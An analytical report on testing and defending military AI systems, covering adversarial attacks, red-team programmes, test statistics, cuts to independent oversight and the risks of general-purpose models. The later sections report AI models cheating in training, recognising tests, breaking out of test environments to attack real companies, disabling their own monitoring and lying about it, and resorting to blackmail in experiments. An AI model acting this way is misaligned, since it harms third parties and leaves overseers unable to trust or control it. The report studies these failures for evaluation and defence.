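In 2021, an Air Force officer returned from an AI fellowship and asked which office she could join to defend the service's algorithms. Defense One (2021) reported that no such office existed. She proposed an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems as an enemy would. Two years later, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) also recommended that the Air Force set up a red-teaming activity for AI, test its systems against the threats the team uncovers, and direct its spending towards addressing them. The report called for research into how much accuracy a system loses when developers make it harder to attack.

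The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, had already started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. DARPA's *GARD*, a summary of the programme, explains that most defences worked only against particular attacks and that the agency wanted broader ones. The researchers made public a virtual testbed, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a collection of pictures of real adversarial patches. By March 2024 the programme was winding down and had handed some of its tools to the Defense Department's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A DARPA official called the defences state of the art, but that only compares them with other defences and doesn't show that they would stop a determined enemy.

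DARPA then turned to systems in the field with its SABER programme. The programme overview, DARPA's *SABER*, says that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes plans for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, the same exercises against drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make the same criticism of civilian practice.

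Kitware (2026), a software company, announced its two-year, $4 million SABER contract only in May 2026, and no results from the exercises appear to be public. The programme addresses the right question, but it has not yet shown how vulnerable any fielded system is.

### Whether an enemy would bother

A sceptic can object that an enemy has cheaper options than attacking the model. An inflatable tank may fool both software and analysts, and jamming cuts a drone's radio link whatever model it carries. Neither requires knowledge of the software. The National Academies partly support this view, having found that most published attacks assume free access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have if the owner has protected it properly.

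The reply is that an attack on a model is expensive to design but cheap to copy. Let *D* be the cost of finding a pattern that works, *c* the cost of printing one, and *k* the cost of a decoy that protects a vehicle equally well. The pattern is cheaper overall when the number of vehicles is greater than:

*D* / (*k* − *c*)

If the pattern costs $2 million to design and $50 a sheet to print, and a decoy costs $10,000 (all invented figures), the pattern is cheaper than decoys for an army with more than about 200 vehicles. The same pattern may work against every drone and every allied force that uses the model. Poland, for example, has bought the same targeting software as the United States. Eckersley gave a similar warning about drones that share code.

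How long a pattern keeps working matters as much as its price. If the defenders notice it and retrain their model within a week, the enemy has to pay for a new design, whereas jamming still works after a software update. Using several different models across a fleet also raises the enemy's costs, but the benefit is limited because attacks often carry over from one model to another. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably kept hidden until a war so that nobody can study them, but such models would have been used less in the field.

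Developers should prepare first for decoys, jamming and intrusion, because an enemy will almost certainly use them. Specialised defences become more worthwhile as more units depend on one model.

### The order of work for a developer

1. Keep provenance records. For every file of training data, these should show who supplied it, who changed it and which versions of the model used it. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file reveals later tampering. The records can't show that the data were clean to begin with, but if a supplier turns out to be compromised, they show which models to suspect.
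2. Control access. Each person and program should be able to reach only the data and models their work requires. Nobody who can change the training data should also be able to change the test data.
3. Harden the host computers by removing software they don't need and installing security updates promptly. They should check the model's fingerprint each time they load it.
4. Attack the version that units will actually use, on its real hardware and with its real sensors, and do so again after each retraining. SABER will give its red team different amounts of information to find out how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The National Academies also advise planting a simulated backdoor, to check that the software monitoring the system notices when it goes wrong.
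5. Add independent sensors, which can help against printed patterns as well as unfamiliar conditions. The software for each sensor should have its own training data, or one poisoned collection could corrupt both.
6. Prepare a way to withdraw the model. Since nobody can be sure of removing a backdoor completely, units need an older version to return to, or a way of working without the software. The provenance records will show whether the older version learned from the same bad data. Developers should also practise a withdrawal and time how long it takes to reach every copy. A drone that is out of contact won't receive the order. They could make its model expire unless someone renews it, but then an enemy could disable the drone by jamming the renewal.

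## Testing: how much evidence is enough

Most of the remedies so far include a test, such as holding back the snow pictures or attacking the finished model. Officials then have to decide whether the results justify giving the system to a unit. That depends on how many trials the testers ran, how closely those trials resembled real use, and whether anyone has changed the system since.

### The stages of testing

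In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes three kinds of test. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for faults in a design before production. In operational testing, the government checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. A learning system also needs tests of the model alone, tests of the whole system in simulation, and a retest after each update.

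| Stage | What testers do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Run it on data kept out of training | Error rates for each condition in the data | Conditions nobody collected, and faults in sensors or displays |
| Simulation | Run the whole system through thousands of artificial missions | Rare combinations, and errors that build up during a mission | Anything the simulator's makers left out or got wrong |
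| Live developmental trials | Operate the real equipment on a range, with engineers present | Faults in hardware, sensors and radio links | Rare failures, and how ordinary users cope |
| Independent operational test | Have ordinary troops carry out realistic missions, with outsiders judging the results | Whether a unit can do its job with the system | Rare failures, and what a real enemy would do |
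| Retest after an update | Repeat the earlier tests on the new version | Whether something that used to work has stopped working | New faults that the old tests do not look for |

A system can do well at one stage of testing and badly at the next. The launcher recogniser, for example, could fail an operational test if its alarms came faster than an analyst could check them. Operational testers therefore study the users as well as the software. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work for the Department of Defense. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting head Carroll Quade called for measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and noted that surveys are often the only way to do so.

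### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and each trial is an independent random sample of those uses. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how high *p* could be and still produce a clean record 5% of the time. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

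*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one trial fails, the chance of seeing one failure or none is about e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.7, so the bound becomes 4.7/*n*.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
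| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The top level of the safety scale that Khlaaf and Myers West describe starts at 1 failure in 10,000, so it would take at least 30,000 clean trials. That is feasible for software that labels stored pictures but not for a missile. Ten clean launches show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% here, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

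A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses is ten times better than a 1-in-1,000 requirement, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Testers who plan 4,700 trials and allow one failure would reject it only about 8% of the time. They have to choose the plan beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the figures look acceptable gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

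### When the trials do not resemble use

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but frames from the same flight share the same light, ground and sensor, so software that gets one frame wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. If every frame from a flight gave the same result, 3,000 correct frames from ten flights would count as only ten trials, and the bound would be 26% instead of 0.1%.

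The trials must also match the mixture of conditions in the field. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only 150 of them took place in snow. The failure rate in snow could then be as high as 2%. In a winter deployment with snow on 70% of missions, the overall rate could be 1.4%, or 14 times what the buyer inferred from the trials. If no trials took place in snow, the failure rate there could be anything.

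Random trials, however many are run, cannot establish the worst an enemy could do, because an enemy does not choose inputs at random. Testers therefore need a red team as well as random trials. General-purpose models are also harder to test because some can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

### What an update does to old evidence

Strictly, the bound applies only to the version tested. When engineers change one part of an ordinary program, they can often retest just that part and whatever depends on it. Retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so fixing errors in snow may cause new ones in the desert. A unit that updated its software every week and wanted 3,000 new trials each time would need to run about 430 a day. Fitting them into the Department of Defense's 30-day deployment deadline would still take 100 a day.

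Retesting a new version of an image recogniser may be easy, because testers can run it overnight on stored pictures, as long as developers have not trained it on them. An autonomous vehicle is harder to retest because its actions change what it sees. If the old version turned right at a junction and the new one turns left, the recording contains no pictures of the road on the left, so testers need a simulator or another live trial.

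Some of the old evidence is still useful after an update. The brakes and radio may be unchanged, and the earlier trials still show which situations are difficult. But someone has to judge how much of the evidence still applies, because the formula can't determine that.

### Getting more from few live trials

Quade accepts that live testing in every combat scenario is "simply not feasible". Testers can manage with fewer trials by choosing them carefully, which statisticians call design of experiments. For the 120 combinations of terrain, weather, sensor and time of day, 20 well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of conditions, such as snow with each sensor and forest at night. These flights would expose any fault that always appears when two particular conditions occur together, but they might miss one that requires three. One flight per pair is also weak evidence of how often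 faults occur.

The US Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO that these let them run far more repetitions and test in weather that the real range does not have that day. But it is hard to know how far to trust simulated results. Suppose a drone completes a million simulated missions without failing, which puts its failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million. Its real failure rate could be higher by the share of missions whose outcome the simulator gets wrong. If testers fly 100 of the missions for real and the simulator is right every time, that share could still be 3%. Testers can therefore guarantee only that the real failure rate is below about 3%, which 100 flights without a failure would have shown without a simulator.

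Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Testers can put a glare that occurs one night in a thousand into every run, correct what goes wrong, and use their live flights for the missions that came closest to failing in simulation. They also have to keep checking the simulator's predictions against physical trials, which DOT&E wants done continuously. The two can differ, as they did when the printed pattern that worked best in Woo and Lee's simulation was not the best outdoors.

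A run-time limiter reduces how much testers need to prove about the learning system. It is a simple program that checks each command and overrides any that would break a fixed rule. Suppose a drone that must stay inside a boundary flies at up to 30 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. At top speed, it covers 15 metres before it starts braking and 90 while it brakes. If the limiter takes control when the drone is 105 metres from the boundary, the drone will stay inside, whatever the learning system commands.

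Engineers can prove mathematically that a drone will stay inside a boundary at every speed up to its maximum and under every possible command, which no number of trials could do. But the proof depends on its assumptions, so false satellite-navigation signals could take the drone across the boundary even if the proof contains no error. Engineers also need to state the rule exactly before they can prove that the system follows it. They can define a boundary by its coordinates, but nobody can define "civilian" in terms of an image's pixels.

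A limiter can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the network gives a dangerous command on at most 1 mission in 100, and the limiter misses at most 1 dangerous command in 100, the drone fails on at most 1 mission in 10,000. Testers could support that figure with about 300 trials of each part without a failure, instead of 30,000 of the complete drone, although their confidence in it would be closer to 90% than 95%. The dangerous commands they use to test the limiter have to resemble those the network would give in use. A limiter that passed its trials with accurate navigation might miss every dangerous command when navigation is jammed.

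Finally, a unit can release a system in stages, starting where a failure would do little harm. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* uses could bring up to 3*m*/*n* failures on average. To keep that figure at one or below, no stage should be larger than a third of all the uses so far. A system with 300 clean trials would get 100 uses in its first stage and 133 in its second, and after eight stages it would have about 3,000 uses, including the trials. This only works if someone checks the outcome of each use. Updating the system partway through also weakens the evidence from earlier stages.

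### Testing earlier and more often

Testing costs less if testers are involved from the start. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin recommends that operators work alongside developers early in a project, because late design changes cost more. He wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". He also proposes that the Department of Defense give its testers and contractors common simulation tools, instead of letting each programme build its own. Technical scores may not match mission performance, so he advises programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

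Wallin also recommends broadening the safety rules for tests to make testing more efficient. Many of these rules exist to protect a crew, and the risk to life is different when nobody is aboard. This implies that testers could relax some rules for uncrewed vehicles, though Wallin does not call for lower standards in general and warns that a failure can still be costly. The argument is sound for a drone over an empty range but weaker where other people are nearby, since an uncrewed boat, for example, can still hit a crewed one.

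GAO reached similar conclusions in December 2025, after comparing the department's test policies with the methods of leading companies. These companies build a basic version, try it out, correct it and repeat, with users commenting throughout. They also use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that testers can experiment on. GAO found some of these practices in the department's policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending.

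GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that testers should help plan each purchase, that testing should be iterative, and that users should have a continuing say. The department and the armed services agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected one, which would have required formal agreements on how users give feedback during testing. It offered instead to recommend in its test manual that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their planning teams. GAO listed all 13 as open in March 2026, with most of the promised revisions due at the end of 2026 or 2027 and one in January 2028.

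### Anduril's failed trials

The American arms company Anduril already develops its products by testing often and correcting what fails. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on several of its failures. In May of that year, the US Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to the Journal's article, as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that more than a dozen boats idled, that an interceptor drone crashed in August and caused a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November.

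Anduril replied that the purpose of a trial is to find faults. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, describing the incidents as a small part of the thousands of tests it carries out each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. This is a good answer to the claim that a crash on a test range proves a product is bad, because a development programme in which nothing ever fails is probably using trials that are too easy.

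But the reply does not show that the products are reliable. To apply the rule of three, a buyer needs the number of trials and failures for one version of one product, in known conditions. Thousands of tests of different products can't be combined into a single failure rate. The company said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters reported that it could not determine how many of the Altius's test flights had failed.

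The boats also failed in an exercise with other vessels nearby, where a fault is more dangerous than on an empty range. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from the company. They warned of "potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said that the exercise had been handled safely. Idling is a reasonable fallback for one boat on open water, but many idle boats near other ships are a hazard. A trial with two or three boats might have revealed the fault at less risk.

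### Cuts to the independent test office

A company and the programme office that chose it both have an interest in how the company's trials turn out. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that someone without that interest would judge the results. As the National Academies note, a Department of Defense directive of January 2023 makes DOT&E responsible for evaluating whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have had rigorous, realistic testing, including against an enemy's actions. The testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. That phrase sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on the judgement of DOT&E's staff.

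In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Only 106 of the posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts. Over roughly the same period, the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. It now had almost four programmes for every post, compared with about two before the cuts.

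GAO examined the effects in a second audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, although it set up new units for cyber and space.

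The audit also covered the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and weapons that the services aim to finish within five years. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, though the services may still have tested the others themselves. Some DOT&E staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for major programmes.

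These figures show that weapons received less scrutiny, but not that the weapons got worse. Defense News points out that GAO identified a risk but confirmed no case of a faulty system reaching troops. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the department had cancelled them. The counts cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how many AI systems lost oversight.

It has also become harder for outsiders to judge. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and other members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also wrote that the department had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

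### Whether testing causes the delay

Hegseth also wants the department to buy and test weapons faster. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. The department's largest programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and programme managers often blame the delay on problems found in testing. The complaint has some merit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed. Engineers could have started repairs sooner if they had seen the findings earlier. The complaint is stronger for AI, because if developers update a model every month, a report that takes six months describes a version no longer in use.

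GAO answers that testing is often only the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal existing problems that would remain if the tests were skipped. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) supports this view, reporting that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and that seven of the eight still on it had not fixed the problem.

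The two positions overlap, since GAO also thinks the department tests too late and too slowly, and DOT&E itself wants to merge developmental and operational tests where it can. The two positions differ over whether fewer independent testers will speed up programmes. The department could find out by counting the months each programme spends waiting for a test or a report, and separately the months it spends fixing the faults the test found. Earlier testing and faster reports would shorten the wait, but a smaller test office could lengthen it, and the repairs would take just as long.

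## Buying and using general-purpose models and agents

Testers can estimate a system's failure rate by counting failures over thousands of trials if the system has one task they can describe. A general-purpose model has no single failure rate, because the same model may draft supply reports and rank targets. The vendor also trained the model mostly for civilian customers, and the military buyer did not observe the training.

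### What changes for the buyer

Armed forces already use these models for more than office work. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Another agent-based tool is meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

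Performance varies widely between tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models invented facts on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and on up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But a buyer still needs a separate figure for each task, because a model that summarises documents well may be poor at recalling a missile's range.

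Suppliers also replace their models often, which Kane and Chaudhry say makes the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. A contract could require the supplier to keep a tested version available and to give notice before withdrawing it, but the buyer would miss the fixes in later versions while using that version.

Training that a buyer never sees can matter a great deal. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy and left them out of the other version's training. That second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that this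 was a mistake. A defence buyer who compared the two on usefulness alone would probably have made the same choice.

### Habits learned for civilian customers

Developers have mostly tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, but CNAS points out that military work regularly requires withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving an enemy, and using force. A model that helps too readily might tell a supply clerk about a planned attack when he asks where to send fuel. One that is too reluctant might refuse to help plan a lawful strike, or might report what it takes for wrongdoing to outsiders.

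Training cannot simply reverse these habits, because the same act is right in one setting and wrong in another. A model that has learned to deceive an enemy must not deceive its own operators. Leading developers have responded with written specifications that rank whose instructions prevail, and they train their models to apply them. (A disagreement over the limits that a supplier may set has already caused a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense.)

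A simpler way to protect secrets is to give the model only the documents that its current user may read, since it cannot reveal what it never received. The use of force has no equally simple safeguard, because whether a strike is permissible depends on facts about the target, and the model may have those facts wrong.

CNAS also suggests that the familiar story of a military machine turning on its makers could influence models trained on it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They found that discussion of AI in the training text contributes to misalignment. Extending this finding to models in military roles is conjecture, and CNAS notes that few researchers have studied whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely.

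### How a decision-support model could mislead a commander

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists ways in which general-purpose models could distort advice about targets. Some are attacks, such as poisoned data, deceptive inputs and backdoors. The others are forms of misalignment, which can occur without any action by an enemy.

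One failure is reward hacking, where a system learns to recommend low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Suppose it earns a point for each recommendation that analysts later confirm, and they can confirm nine out of ten parked lorries but only three out of ten hidden command posts. Recommending ten lorries earns nine points and recommending ten command posts earns three, even if the commander thinks one command post is worth ten lorries. An error rate would not reveal the problem, because the system would look more accurate than one that did what the commander wanted. Someone would have to compare the mix of recommended targets with the commander's priorities.

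A system might also give commanders the answers they want, which researchers call sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software that gives a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Training on officers' ratings could unintentionally produce this if officers rate plans with low estimates more highly. Testers can check for it by submitting the same strike several times and changing only what the user says he hopes to do. The estimate should stay the same, so a drop from 12 civilians to 5 when the user sounds keen to attack would show that the user's wishes are affecting it.

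The memo's example of goal misgeneralisation is a system rewarded for advice "coherent with existing doctrine" that then performs badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. That objective is arguably bad from the start, because doctrine is only a proxy for the good decisions commanders want. The last item on the memo's list is advice that escalates a conflict, which models have also given in simulated crises.

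Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed all these failures in experiments with leading models, and that the failures could plausibly affect military operations. The military examples are illustrations, not cases from systems in use.

### Why misalignment might be worse than unreliability

CNAS argues that misaligned systems, which pursue the wrong goal, need separate treatment from unreliable ones, which make mistakes while pursuing the right goal. Its reasons are that a misaligned system's faults can stay hidden in tests, compound over many steps and get worse as the system becomes more capable.

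The claim about tests is true but applies more widely than CNAS suggests. A recogniser that relies on sandy backgrounds can also pass its tests and then fail in snow, even though it has no goal of its own. General-purpose models add another difficulty because some can recognise a test. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, against less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The Decoder reported a similar doubt about a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research, in which models showed signs of recognising that researchers were testing them.

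A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the share of real tasks on which a model misbehaves and *a* the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, then:

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

If *a* is 80%, a model that misbehaves on 5% of real tasks will misbehave on only 1% of tests. A clean test record is also weaker evidence, because only the tests the model didn't recognise count. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, but if the model recognised 240 of them, the remaining 60 only put it below 5%. This is a bad case rather than a typical one, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would.

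Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic put its models through simulated hacking exercises, and in every run where a model did serious harm, it treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. Such a test may exaggerate the danger, so a buyer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the true rate of harmful behaviour is always higher than the measured one.

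### How cheating in training can spread

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. They told models about loopholes in the scoring of programming tasks, then trained them on those tasks by reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. According to CNAS, standard safety training afterwards made these models behave well on prompts like those used in the training, but they remained misaligned on other tasks.

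In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that honest code would fail. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated tasks, including one where the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by inventing a legal violation and blaming a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more on these tests, while those that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

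The original study found that when the training instructions said exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to see itself as a rule-breaker. Jose and Stastny found the same effect, but they mention another team that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried to teach the idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking in interviews and debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a misalignment scale where 1 is the worst, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. If the documents made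 no difference, all four runs would outscore the other five by chance about once in 126 times.

The model in these experiments is smaller than today's leading ones, and its makers did not train it for defence work. Even so, the results should worry a buyer who plans to train a model further. If a ministry trains a model on its own tasks and the scoring has a loophole, the model could begin to misbehave beyond those tasks, even if it did not do so when the ministry acquired it. Asking the model about its values beforehand would be a poor way to predict the outcome.

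### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. The company later found a fourth. In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions set no limits on where it could search.

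When Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information, it searched further and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the worst it downloaded user data and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it described the website as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

To publish a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use, Mythos 5 needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. After failing to find money for a phone number, it opened an account with a free email service and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour, and Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay",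 but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

An internal research model attacked a third organisation and stopped after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up its impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

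Anthropic first judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models' reasoning included statements that the targets were simulated. It changed its mind after further experiments, in which other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the rest of the run and were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. Making the situation look more real barely changed what Mythos 5 did unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning that favoured continuing the task.

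The experiments with Opus 4.7 are the most useful to a buyer. In them, Anthropic replayed parts of the attack after altering the model's input.

| What Anthropic added | Share of replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

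The actions in this table include harmless ones, such as reading public pages. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that did not change its behaviour, but a clear statement that it lacked permission did. Writing down which systems are off limits is therefore worth the small effort, but it would be unwise to rely on this for every model, because Mythos 5 explained away the evidence it had.

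### Whether errors compound

CNAS expects a misaligned system's errors to add up, whereas ordinary errors partly cancel. Suppose each of a logistics program's 400 decisions is one truckload too high or too low. If the direction is random, the total will typically be wrong by about √400, or 20 truckloads, but if every error goes the same way, it will be wrong by 400. A fuel gauge that always reads low also produces errors in one direction, so consistent errors alone do not show whether a system is misaligned or faulty.

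How a system responds to being blocked is a better sign. Anthropic replayed two of the attacks with a filter that stops dangerous actions. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action. One correction from an operator may not be enough to stop a system that behaves like Mythos 5.

Long tasks are risky even if each step is fairly safe. One of the Opus 4.7 runs lasted 2,074 actions. If an agent had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of overstepping its permission at each action, it would overstep at least once in 87% of runs that long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and that the company paused access to it. One cause was that OpenAI's models remembered instructions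 less well on long runs. OpenAI found that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction is an ordinary reliability fault, so misalignment and unreliability are harder to separate in practice than CNAS implies.

### Whether more able models are worse

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight of its models on them. In one set, the model had an impossible hacking task, and in another, it had an ordinary technical task that it could complete only by crossing the boundary of its test environment.

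| Model | Serious harm in hacking task | Tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried to cross the boundary, but it did serious harm in the hacking task more often than the oldest model. Anthropic warns that the percentages are probably too high because the testing software tried to provoke misbehaviour, but they still show that misbehaviour does not simply rise with ability. AISI found the same for cheating.

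CNAS makes a stronger case that each failure can do more harm as models become more capable. A weaker model could not have registered the account, published the package and used the stolen password. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. Buyers who read that a new version misbehaves less often should ask what it could do that the old one could not.

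### The objection that the experiments are contrived

Much of the evidence for misalignment comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to provoke it. In a well-known example from June 2025, models facing replacement found evidence of an executive's affair in his emails, and leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the researchers agreed that a model would seldom face so many pressures to misbehave at once. Good examples are also hard to collect. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) invited the public to submit clear, reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended goals, and gave awards to nine of 295 submissions. The low share may reflect strict judging as much as a shortage of misbehaviour.

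The 2026 incidents answer part of this objection, because nobody designed them to provoke misbehaviour and they affected real organisations. Two of these organisations had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. Configuration mistakes were not always to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

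OpenAI has since reported misbehaviour in routine software work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

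Still, the four break-ins involved only seven runs. Dividing seven by the total of 141,006 runs doesn't give a useful failure rate, because most of the other runs may never have offered a route to a real target. The models had also been told to hack something, and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

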